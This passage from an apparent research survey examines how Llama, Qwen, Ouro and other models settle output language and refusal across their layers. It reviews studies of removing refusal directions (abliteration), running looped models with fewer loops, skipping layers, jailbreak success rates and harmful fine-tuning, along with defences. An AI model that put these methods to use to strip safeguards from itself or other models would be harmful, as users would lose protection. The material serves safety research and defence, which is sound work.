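Dumas and colleagues had previously found that a non-English target language takes effect at a much earlier layer. They copied the last token's vector from a German-to-Italian prompt into a French-to-Chinese prompt, again in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, with a different word to translate in each. Suppose the Italian prompt asks for "book" and the Chinese one for "lemon". When the vector is copied at layers 0 to 11, the model still writes "lemon" in Chinese. From layer 12 it writes "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 16 "libro", the Italian for "book".

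The target language therefore entered the vector at a relative depth of 0.38 and the concept at about 0.5. Language comes before content in both studies, but the results differ on how early a language other than English takes effect. Italian may belong with the well-resourced Latin-script languages that switched early in Gemma. The tasks also differed, since Dumas and colleagues looked at the probability of a single next word and Qian and Scherrer at whole sentences. The order may depend on the task too. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall, by Fierro and colleagues, in which the concept entered before the language.

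In Llama-2 7B, the logit lens favours English until the last few layers, yet the vector for Italian can make the model answer in Italian from layer 12. The English words in the middle layers are therefore compatible with the model having already represented the target language. It could represent "answer in Italian" as an instruction long before it selects an Italian word, just as Llama-3.1-8B seems to represent "put this in the past tense" ten layers before the verb appears.

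### Tuning the last layers

*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) used the late switch to correct replies in the wrong language. In Qwen-3-32B (64 layers), the logit lens showed mostly English until about layer 55, a relative depth of 0.86. Activations for the same prompt in different languages also stayed very similar until then and diverged slightly afterwards. In Bloom-7.1B, English was never prominent, and the target language was visible in early layers, weakened in the middle layers and recovered after layer 20.

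Qwen often answered correctly in the wrong language. On knowledge questions written entirely in Spanish, it got 76 per cent right but gave only 0.3 per cent of its replies in Spanish. Across five non-English languages, an average of 34 per cent of its replies were in the right language. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in one of these languages, that share fell to 8 per cent, while accuracy rose from 47 to 60 per cent.

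Tamo and colleagues then trained only the last two layers of Qwen, using business questions with reasoning written out in the language of the question. The table shows the results on other subjects, with instructions in English:

| Version of Qwen-3-32B | Replies in the right language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| All layers trained | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Last two layers trained | 99.6% | 74.4% |
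| Randomly chosen layers trained | 98.3% | 1.7% |

Training only the last two layers was nearly as effective as training every layer, and it changed only 3 to 5 per cent of the parameters. Afterwards, the lens showed more of the target language only in the late layers, and the similarity between languages in the middle layers stayed the same.

This makes the last layers a practical place to correct the language, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally chooses the language there, because training them can change the words whatever the earlier layers represent. Training random layers also produced the right language 98 per cent of the time on this test, though only about half the time on some others, and it ruined the model's answers. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of layers matters for keeping the model's abilities, but it is less informative about where the model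 controls language.

The correction can also make a model answer English prompts in other languages. After five passes through the training data, a model with its last two layers trained replied in English to 98 per cent of English prompts. Training the last three layers reduced this to 30 per cent, and training the last five reduced it to 9 per cent. The training set contained no English questions, so some versions may have learned to avoid English instead of following the language of the question.

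### Replies in the wrong language

Researchers call this error language confusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes replies entirely in the wrong language, replies with some lines in the wrong language, and replies with single foreign words or phrases. It found severe confusion in the Llama and Mistral chat models it tested.

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) used the tuned lens to list the ten most likely tokens at each layer of Llama3-8B just before it switched to the wrong language. They compared these cases with replies in the right language. In both groups, English tokens dominated the early and middle layers. In the last few layers, tokens of the target language overtook them in the correct replies, but English tokens remained dominant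 in the confused ones.

English was visible through the tuned lens, even though Wendler and colleagues had expected that lens to hide it. The English is therefore not just a quirk of the untrained lens, although a tuned lens can also be biased if its training text is mostly English.

Nie and colleagues conclude that confusion is mainly a failure of the last layers to move from English to the target language. The lens does show the failure there, but the two groups are defined by the language of the next token, so they have to differ at the output wherever the cause lies. The cause could be earlier, such as a signal for the target language that is too weak for the last layers to act on. Qwen's results also suggest an earlier cause, since it failed to keep to the right language much more often when the instructions were in English, and instructions affect the model from the first layer.

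Changes to the late layers can still prevent language confusion, where a model generates text in the wrong language. Nie and colleagues scored each feed-forward neuron by how much it raised the probability of the wrong-language token, and found that the highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the last layers. This kind of score tends to favour late layers, as it did in Sarvam-30B. But editing just 100 of these neurons substantially reduced the confusion without harming the model's general ability, which is better evidence that they contribute to it.

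The first wrong token also affects the rest of the reply. Nie and colleagues replaced it with the token that a version of the model with multilingual training would have written, then let the original model continue. The share of replies with every line in the right language rose from 36.5 to 68.9 per cent on average, compared with 96.8 per cent for the multilingual version. Correcting a single token can therefore keep many replies in the right language, but in others the model switches again later, so the first word does not always settle the language of a long reply.

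*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points where Qwen3-8B risked switching languages because the tokens it might pick included one from another language. The wrong-language token ranked first in 57 per cent of these cases, so always choosing the most likely token would not prevent the error. Yet a token in the right language was among the top three 99 per cent of the time. The last layers had nearly always produced a suitable candidate but often ranked it too low, and the paper blocks tokens from the unwanted languages after the last layer has run.

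## What happens to refusal when a model runs fewer layers

Most of the experiments so far edited a model's activations while every layer still ran. Leaving out part of the computation is a cruder test. If a model recognises harm in its early layers and completes its refusal in later ones, a shortened pass should lose the refusal first. This also matters in practice, because operators shorten the computation to make models cheaper and faster, and they may check only that the answers are still good.

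### Looped models

An ordinary model soon stops producing language when layers are missing, but a looped model can run at several depths. It applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and the operator chooses the number of repetitions, or loops, when the model runs. If $h_k$ is the vector after $k$ loops and $x$ is the input, each loop computes

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$$

with the same weights in $f$ every time.

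Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) studied two families of looped models in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. Ouro normally runs its whole stack of layers four times. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers (*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, 2026), so a token passes through 96 layers at four loops and 48 at two. Huginn-0125 repeats only its middle section, on average 32 times during training.

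### Scoring replies that may be broken

Azizi and colleagues gave the models 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests and computed the refusal gap:

$$\text{refusal gap} = R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of each kind of request that the model refuses. A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. A second measure, harmful compliance, is the share of harmful requests that receive real, on-topic help. A judge model labels the replies.

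With few loops, a model may ramble without refusing, and the judge can misclassify this as compliance. One reply about evading plagiarism detection ended in ".com" repeated more than 180 times, and the judge labelled it harmful compliance. The researchers therefore discarded any reply in which more than 25 per cent of the three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or more than 2 per cent of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice.

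They also measured refusal in four ways. They let the model write freely up to a token limit, cut its reasoning short and made it answer, and trimmed each reply to the length of the shortest reply to the same request at any depth. The fourth method generated no text and compared the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with that of a fixed refusal.

At two or more loops, the three methods that generate text gave refusal gaps within 0.035 of each other. The method that doesn't generate text gave supporting results in Ouro-1.4B and in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version with extra reasoning training. The Thinking version favoured the complying sentence for 40.5 per cent of harmful requests at four loops and 77 per cent at one, while the share for harmless requests barely changed. In Ouro-1.4B, the share for harmful requests hardly changed either, but at one loop the complying sentence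 became more probable relative to the refusal on harmful requests and less probable on harmless ones. The method found no effect in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

### Refusal, maths and harm recognition

The table shows the main results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. Maths accuracy comes from 120 grade-school word problems, and the researchers trained a separate harm probe for each loop.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
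|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths accuracy | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.792 | 0.775 |
| Harmful compliance | 0.622 | 0.205 | 0.054 | 0.038 |
| Refusal gap | 0.133 | 0.644 | 0.785 | 0.827 |
| Harm probe (AUC) | 0.967 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| Replies to harmful requests that passed the filter | 38% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

At two loops, the model keeps 89 per cent of its maths accuracy, while harmful compliance rises by a factor of 5.3. That factor is large partly because the starting rate is low. In percentage points, accuracy falls by about 8 and compliance rises by about 17, so an operator who checked only maths accuracy would still miss the larger change.

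The probe's near-perfect score after one loop fits the idea that recognition comes before refusal, but the comparison favours recognition. A new probe for each loop can use the information in whatever form it takes there, whereas refusals and maths answers have to pass through the model's own output step. Maths accuracy also fell much further than the probe's score. Comparing refusal with maths is fairer but gives a weaker result. At one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 16 per cent of its refusal gap and 40 per cent of its maths accuracy, a statistically clear difference. Refusal also fell further than maths in the other two Ouro models compared, but the confidence intervals for those differences include zero.

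*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, had already reported that harmful replies become rarer with more loops. The paper attributes this to the model getting better at recognizing harmful requests. As the loops increased, harmful and harmless requests moved further apart along the main axes of variation, and the requests that drew unsafe replies were mostly near the boundary between the two groups. The two accounts could both be right, since a probe can read harm along an axis with little variance, and some requests may still be hard for the model to classify.

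Running more loops made Ouro more vulnerable to some jailbreaks and less vulnerable to others. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) used three automated methods to search for jailbreaks. Average attack success rose from 30 per cent at one loop to 61 per cent at four in Ouro-1.4B, and from 48 to 71 per cent in Ouro-2.6B. Azizi and colleagues found that fixed jailbreak templates worked best at one loop. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a role-play template raised harmful compliance from 8 to 72 per cent at four loops. With the same template at one loop, compliance was 83 per cent.

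The two studies may conflict because Wang and colleagues did not filter out broken text. Their one-loop models may have resisted some attacks only because they could not write a usable answer. The other study's filter removed 42 per cent of Ouro-1.4B's replies to harmful requests when the model ran one loop.

### A refusal direction that has not settled

Azizi and colleagues computed a refusal direction after each loop and compared it with the direction after four loops to find out what the shallow models lack. After one loop, the cosine similarity was 0.412 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.486 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.842 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. They conclude that the model has recognised the harm by then, but that the direction that turns recognition into refusal is still changing.

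The largest model fits this account, since it also kept the largest share of its refusal gap. The two smaller models do not, because Ouro-1.4B had the lower cosine of the two but kept 36 per cent of its gap, compared with 16 per cent for the Thinking version.

Removing or adding the direction also gave mixed results. Removing it at four loops cut refusals of harmful requests from 95 to 13 per cent in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98 to 75 per cent in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95 to 89 per cent in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Adding it to Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at one loop raised the refusal gap from −0.170 to +0.220. Adding a random direction of the same length raised the gap to −0.050, so nearly a third of the increase may not be specific to refusal. In the other two models, adding the direction increased refusals of harmless requests about as much as refusals of harmful ones.

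### Repairs without retraining

Ouro has a gate that can stop the loops early. Its developers trained the gate to estimate whether another loop would improve the prediction, so there is no particular reason to expect it to respond to harm. Azizi and colleagues found that the average number of loops for harmful and harmless requests never differed by more than 0.058.

The paper counts the gate as a failed repair, but its figures for Ouro-1.4B are more favourable. At the setting that stops earliest, the gate used 1.85 loops on average and kept a refusal gap of 0.703, compared with 0.712 at four loops and 0.534 at a fixed two (all before filtering). The gate may have given more loops to the requests that needed them. It brought almost no benefit in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and slightly reduced the gap in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

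In a simulation, choosing the number of loops by the type of request did little better than a fixed number either, even when the router was given correct labels for which requests were harmful. Picking the best of four loop counts for each request after the results were in gave a gap of 0.896 with 1.52 loops on average, but this method would raise the score even if the outcomes differed only by chance.

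### Training at random depths

Standard safety training corrects only the prediction after the last loop. Azizi and colleagues compared it with training that corrects the prediction after one randomly chosen loop for each example. Both versions trained a small set of added weights on the same data, which included 1,200 harmful requests paired with refusals. The table gives the results for Ouro-1.4B at one loop, and maths accuracy at four loops.

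| Version | Harmful compliance | Harmless requests refused | Refusal gap | Maths, one loop | Maths, four loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.270 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.433 | 0.783 |
| Trained at the last loop | 0.009 | 0.865 | 0.118 | 0.317 | 0.800 |
| Trained at random loops | 0.008 | 0.585 | 0.399 | 0.300 | 0.783 |

Both kinds of training nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but standard training did so by making the model refuse almost everything. The advantage of training at random depths held across three runs, with an average gap of 0.430 at one loop, compared with 0.066 for standard training. Maths accuracy at four loops averaged 0.750 over those runs, four problems in 120 below the released model, so training at random depths reduces maths accuracy at full depth little or not at all.

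Running the model with one loop remains impractical, because it still refuses more than half of harmless requests and solves fewer maths problems than before. With two loops, a more realistic setting, random-depth training cut compliance with harmful requests from 23.6 to 1.2 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 15 to 28 per cent.

After standard training, Huginn-0125 complied with 19.4 per cent of harmful requests at four loops, against 3.1 per cent at 32. Random-depth training kept harmful compliance at or below 4 per cent at every depth tested, but some of this reduction came from refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones. With random-depth training, the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests was 0.379 at four loops, compared with 0.453 after standard training, and almost zero at one loop.

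Training at every depth is not enough if the training signal is poor. Wang and colleagues trained Ouro to prefer one reply over the other in each pair and averaged the loss over all four loops. This worked no better than training on the last loop alone. In 44 per cent of the pairs both replies were unsafe, so learning to prefer one of them would not teach the model to refuse. Their method, SafeBridge, adds safety labels for each reply and separate adjustments for loops two to four. It reduced the average attack success rate in Ouro-1.4B from 50.4 to 4.6 per cent.

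### Removing layers from ordinary models

Running fewer loops might damage refusal because less computation damages the model's abilities in general. As a control, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model with 28 layers. With seven layers left, it produced strings of meaningless syllables, which the judge labelled as refusals whether or not the request was harmful. The filter missed most of this text because the text wasn't repetitive.

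Only the smallest cuts are informative. With two layers removed, the model kept 62 per cent of its maths accuracy and 89 per cent of its refusal gap, although only 35 per cent of its replies to harmful requests passed the filter. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 80 to 67 per cent, and the gap stayed large partly because refusals of harmless requests fell to zero. Azizi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that refusal is the last thing an ordinary model loses.

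In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss of refusal in four small chat models after removing the layers whose outputs were most similar to their inputs.

| | Azizi and colleagues | Dhoka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers removed | One or two of 28, apparently the last ones | Two of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 in SmolLM2-1.7B, seven of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B; never the last layer |
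| Retraining before the test | None | None |
| Scoring of broken text | Mostly removed by a filter; the rest could count as refusal | Counted as not refusing |
| Refusal of harmful requests | From 80% to 67–78% | From 66–97% to 29–51% |
| Maths accuracy kept | 62–86% | 0–7% |

The first column covers Qwen3-1.7B only. Both studies found that ordinary models lose maths faster than refusal, but their figures for how much refusal survives differ. Scoring may account for part of the difference. Dhoka and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases, so garbled text lowered the refusal rate. They did not check whether the other replies were harmful.

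They then retrained the shortened models on one million tokens. An equal mixture of six kinds of data, including the original model's replies to harmful requests, restored a combined score for refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones to 96–104 per cent of its original value. In Qwen, a mixture without safety examples restored some useful abilities, but the model refused only 50 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 97 per cent originally, and 6 per cent of safe ones, compared with 51 per cent. Retraining a shortened model only on useful tasks may therefore bring back its answers but leave it refusing too few unsafe requests.

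### Skipping layers for individual tokens

Other systems decide for each token which layers to skip. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, tested two of them on the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct with harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. The share of unsafe replies rose from 8.33 per cent in the full model to 41.67 per cent with FlexiDepth and 31.25 per cent with DiffSkip.

DiffSkip's result is hard to interpret because 92 per cent of its replies fell into repetition. Two models with only 24 of the 32 layers also repeated themselves in 89 and 98 per cent of replies, yet the classifier judged 42 and 60 per cent of them unsafe. So the same kind of repetitive text can count as a refusal, a failure to refuse or an unsafe answer, depending on the scoring.

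FlexiDepth, which skips layers only in the second half of the network, is the better test because it repeated itself in only 4 per cent of replies. When Li and Harris restored all the skipped layers, unsafe replies fell to 7.6 per cent. Restoring them only while the model processed the prompt was almost as effective (9.6 per cent), but restoring them only while it wrote the reply had little effect (36.4 per cent). Much of the computation behind these refusals therefore happens before the model starts writing its reply.

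Harm was already detectable at layer 16, with an AUC of 0.946, but restoring layer 18 or layer 20 alone during prompt processing still reduced unsafe replies from 50 to 21.9 per cent, in what appears to be a sample of 32 prompts. Restoring layer 32 made no difference. This is weak evidence against a role for the last layer, because changing it during prompt processing can directly affect only the first token of the reply. Single layers also seldom determine the outcome, since skipping one turned a refusal into a harmful reply in six prompt–layer pairs and left 170 refusals unchanged.

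Li and Harris used these findings to build SafeDepth, which trains a router to choose the layers for each token. The router first learns to save computation without making the text worse. They then search for changes to the router's choices that would make an unsafe reply safe, and train the router to make those changes. On WildJailbreak, 30.21 per cent of SafeDepth's replies were unsafe, compared with 41.67 per cent of FlexiDepth's. In another test, SafeDepth refused 4 per cent of safe requests, while FlexiDepth refused 12 per cent. SafeDepth was also slightly more accurate at maths.

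SafeDepth's unsafe rate is still more than three times that of the full model. It used 30 per cent less computation than the full model on maths problems, but about 35 per cent more on the harmful requests, where its replies were twice as long. An operator who measures savings per token would miss this increase, because a short refusal takes less computation in total than a long harmful answer.

### Loops are not late layers

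The results from looped models support the idea that a model can need more steps of computation to refuse than to form a readable harm signal. They do not show that the last layers of an ordinary model produce its refusals, because even one loop of Ouro runs every layer, including the last, and pretraining rewarded useful predictions after each loop. Cutting the last layers off an ordinary model removes layers that help turn its internal representation into words, and nothing in its training prepared it for this.

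In ordinary models, the more specific evidence points nearer the middle. Layers 18 and 20 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct are at relative depths of 0.56 and 0.63, close to where adding harm lost much of its effect in Sarvam-30B. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the effect of copying weights from safety-trained models into their counterparts without safety training. The feed-forward blocks that increased refusal most were in layers 8 to 11, around mid-depth, in both pairs of models tested. Adding more blocks from the safety-trained model sometimes reduced refusal again. Neither the number of layers nor a safety score at full depth can therefore replace a test of the configuration that users will get.

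## Does late commitment make these behaviours easier to subvert?

If a small step near the end of the network determines whether the model refuses, then by that point the model has processed the request and may have computed much of a useful answer. Someone who could alter that step would change the behaviour while keeping the model's abilities, and safety training in the earlier layers would not prevent it. The same would hold for any other property determined late in the network.

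The argument that late commitment makes these behaviours easier to subvert assumes that the model settles each one late, in a concentrated step and separately from its abilities, and that an attacker can reach that step. Lateness matters less than it seems, because someone who can edit a model's weights can edit an early layer as easily as a late one. A late edit would work better for the attacker only if it damaged the answer less or left the model too few layers to undo the change.

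| Property | Late? | Concentrated? | Separable from ability? | Can a prompt change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Wording late, choice often near the middle | One direction in many models | Largely | Sometimes |
| Truthfulness | No: first third for instructed lying, middle for sycophancy | 46 attention heads for lying in Llama-2-70b-chat | Partly | Yes, with an instruction or an opinion |
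| Persona | Unknown | A few attention heads in two small models | Factual knowledge survives | Yes, with an assigned role |
| Output language | Words late, target language earlier | Training two of 64 layers corrects it in Qwen-3-32B | Yes | Yes, with a request |

Output language fits the argument best, because retraining the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B corrected it without harming the answers. But the signal that separates related languages resisted late patching in Gemma-3-4B. Users can also change the language, or make a model lie or play a character, with a prompt and no access to late layers. The argument matters most for refusal, which developers train models to maintain even against the user's wishes.

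### Few dimensions matter more than late layers

Refusal is easy to remove from many open models, but the most effective directions for removing it come from before the late layers. *Refusal Structure Across Models* compares seven small chat models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions with the greatest effect come from layers 9 to 11, about a third of the way through. From about layer 15 on, the directions at different layers are nearly identical but have little effect. This similarity suggests later layers mostly pass on a refusal that earlier layers have already set up.

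The weights that safety training changes are not concentrated in the last layers either. *Localizing Safety Alignment* also copied the weights of whole groups of layers and tested the results on three sets of 30 harmful requests. In the Llama pair, copying the first half of the layers restored 18, 2 and 10 refusals, copying the second half restored 0, 2 and 0, and copying the last five layers restored none. In a Qwen-based pair, the second half did at least as well as the first, but the last five layers restored only 2 to 7 refusals per set.

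Models lose refusal easily when it occupies few directions. Removing one direction made four of the seven small models comply in about 80 to 96 per cent of cases. The figure was 39 per cent for Phi-3-mini, and 21 and 15 per cent for the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, whose refusals involve several directions.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) separates concentration from depth. It compares Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions given further training under small adversarial disturbances. For each version, the researchers measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts lies in its two largest components, then removed that version's refusal direction.

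| Version | Share in two largest components | Harmful requests still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 20% |
| Disturbances added to the input vectors | 49% | 38% |
| Disturbances added at layer 4 | 74% | 17% |

In all three versions, removal worked best at layer 14 of 32, so depth does not explain the differences. The least concentrated version kept the most refusals, but the gap between 20 and 17 per cent is within the margin of error, and three versions of one model are too few to establish a general rule.

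Refusal is not always confined to a few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that removes it from GPT-OSS-20B while leaving the text coherent. A direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed 4 per cent of refusals, and one taken from the last token of the reasoning reversed none. A third, averaged over the reasoning, eliminated 88 per cent of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent.

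When removing one direction is enough to subvert a behaviour, the model's abilities mostly survive. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Removing the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged, but made the model less likely to refuse open-ended versions of the questions. This is good evidence that refusal and stored knowledge are separable, although choosing a letter requires less of a model than writing a long answer.

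### Redundant layers and damaged text

Refusal can occupy few dimensions and still involve many layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an edit that removes refusal works just as well when it skips the layer with the largest individual effect. So no single layer is necessary, but the layers may not hold independent copies of refusal, because the residual stream carries what one layer writes to the next, where the edit can still remove it.

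Suppose ten layers each add 10 points of refusal, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 50. If all ten write along the same direction, disabling one layer leaves 90 points, so the model still refuses, but removing that direction after the last layer leaves none. If they write along ten perpendicular directions, removing one direction also leaves 90. Spreading refusal across layers therefore protects it against losing one layer, but not against losing a direction that all the layers share.

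The best evidence for a vulnerable late step comes from *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), where removing the refusal direction in the last layer alone eliminated explicit refusals. The direction therefore remains important all the way to the output. But a reply without a refusal phrase may still be harmless. When Khindkar and Povarova ablated a group of features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, formal refusals to prompts about the model's own instructions fell from 65 to 40 per cent. Most of the lost refusals became deflections, which rose from 35 to 50 per cent.

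Forcing activations in late layers also tends to damage the text, as it did in Sarvam-30B and Gemma-2-9B-IT. This may be because few layers remain to bring the vector back into a form the output step can use. An attacker who wants a usable answer gains little from a late edit that damages the text.

### What a prompt can reach

Anyone with a model's weights can change any layer directly, while a customer of a fine-tuning service can change the weights only by supplying training examples. Most users can only write prompts, which enter at the first layer and affect a late layer only through the layers in between.

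Prompts can still weaken a late signal. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) reports that adversarial prompts have much the same internal effect as removing the refusal direction. But *HARC* found that the effect at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B depended on the type of prompt. Successful persona prompts lowered the refusal signal but kept the harm signal, and requests disguised as code lowered both. Reworded requests lowered the harm signal, and the model complied even though the refusal signal stayed active.

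This last case fits poorly with the idea of a single late switch, because a refusal signal was present near the output and did not stop the answer. More generally, late commitment gives prompt writers no special advantage. They can change how the model interprets a request, and this can affect its choice whether it makes that choice at layer 10 or layer 28.

### Alignment that reaches only the first few tokens

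A refusal can also be shallow in tokens, which is a separate weakness. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, describe it with the probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the reply's first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Safety training can make the product tiny by making the first factor tiny, even if the second stays close to 1. The model then almost never starts a harmful reply, but would continue one already started.

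Qi and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B differ from their base models mainly in how they predict the first few tokens of harmful replies. Even a base model, which has had no safety training, looks safe when its reply starts with a refusal. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot".

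As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The training reduced the share of harmful results from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, and from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent when they supplied 40. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness dropped slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the training.

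They also tried a fine-tuning method that keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. After training on 100 harmful examples with this method, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint lowered Llama's accuracy on maths problems from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent when it was fine-tuned on them, but did not lower Gemma's.

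Later methods extend safety behaviour further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages and measures how strongly it suppresses unsafe text at each token. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models still detect harm deep into a reply, but that the signal is clear mainly at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. Inserting those tokens again partway through a reply makes the signal available there. Shallow alignment may therefore result more from models failing to refuse when they detect harm than from failing to detect it.

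### Protecting layers during fine-tuning

If refusal depended on a known set of layers, a provider could freeze them, leaving their weights unchanged while a customer fine-tunes the rest. Lee and colleagues tested this on six chat models that had nearly stopped refusing after fine-tuning on harmful examples. They ran the original and damaged versions of each model on the same text and, one layer at a time, copied the original's whole vector at every token into the damaged model. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned abruptly at layers 15 to 17 of 32. Later layers could therefore still turn an undamaged vector into a refusal, although fine-tuning had changed them too.

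Freezing every layer up to this depth did not protect refusal from training on 100 harmful examples. Llama refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 92 to 96 per cent originally, and the other five models refused at most 4 per cent. In the frozen Llama, the damage had moved, and refusals returned only when the researchers copied the vector at layer 27 or 28. A provider therefore can't necessarily defend refusal at a layer where it can be restored.

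Freezing did help against small amounts of harmful data. Llama still refused after ten harmful examples but not after 25. When 5 per cent of a 100-example training set was harmful, the model learned its task and still refused 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests. When 15 per cent was harmful, refusals fell to 8 to 14 per cent. Freezing therefore protects a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but it does not stop someone who can choose how many to include.

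Lee and colleagues also trained only four layers at a time. When they trained the first four, at least half of the replies were unsafe in all six models. When they trained the last four, refusals became rare in five models, but the share of unsafe replies varied widely. It reached 70 to 75 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 28 per cent in Tulu-3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and two OLMo-2 models. Training the last four layers was therefore a poor way to get harmful answers from those four models, contrary to the argument that late commitment makes these behaviours easier to subvert.

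The damage that fine-tuning does to refusal can be confined to a few dimensions. After short fine-tuning, removing the two largest directions from the weight changes restored refusal rates to between 76 and 100 per cent in four models. In Llama, longer training made this repair much less effective, and an attacker who anticipated it defeated it completely.

Another approach protects directions instead of layers. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, keep the base model frozen and train small edits to its activations, with a penalty for changing the part that carries refusal:

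$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{h}-h)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde{h}-h$ is the edit, $P_{\text{ref}}$ keeps only its component in the refusal subspace, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Attacks succeeded 1 to 3 per cent of the time after training with the penalty on ten harmful examples, compared with 68 to 75 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on three other tasks was 6 to 10 points lower. The safety gain may be smaller than it looks, because 21 to 35 per cent of the protected models' replies appear to receive the worst rating in the paper's separate harm scores. Like freezing, the method requires the defender to control the training, so it cannot stop someone who downloads the weights.

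### Training against perturbed activations

Developers can instead train a model to refuse while something disturbs its activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applied this idea to jailbreaks, and Yu and colleagues used removal of the refusal direction as the disturbance. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, remove it at random layers $l$ and token positions $t$:

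$$\tilde{h}_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(\hat{r}\cdot h_{l,t})\,\hat{r}$$

The refusal direction $\hat{r}$ has length 1, and $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are randomly 0 or 1. Training removes the direction only where both are 1, and the model has to learn to refuse anyway. As with training looped models at random depths, the aim is for refusal to survive when part of the usual computation is missing. Some training replies also start with 20 to 25 harmful tokens, so the method addresses depth in both layers and tokens. Xie and colleagues report about 95 per cent fewer successful attacks across four model families and six kinds of attack, with little loss of ability.

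They computed $\hat{r}$ once, before training, because updating it during training proved unstable. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, object that such training makes a model robust only to the loss of that direction, and that an attacker can estimate a new one from the finished model. The comparison by Abbas and colleagues supports this concern. The version trained with disturbances at layer 4 better withstood the removal of directions computed from other models, but it refused least often when they removed its own direction.

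INSEP therefore tries to make the direction harder to estimate. If $p$ is an activation's position along the current refusal direction, training lowers

$$d = \frac{(\bar{p}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

while further terms preserve the model's refusals and its helpful answers. A low $d$ means that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction, so removing it no longer removes what distinguishes them. Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and INSEP had the best average score. The score also takes account of whether replies are coherent and direct, since a harm classifier treats gibberish as safe. They did not test harmful fine-tuning.

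Hiding the refusal direction by editing the weights has brought smaller gains. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, raised the refusal score after an attack by 2.16 points in Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points in Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma, the edit reduced general ability more and left the rate of harmful output about the same, despite the additional refusals. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) changes how the model words its refusals, which spreads the refusal over more tokens.

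### Coupling harmfulness and refusal

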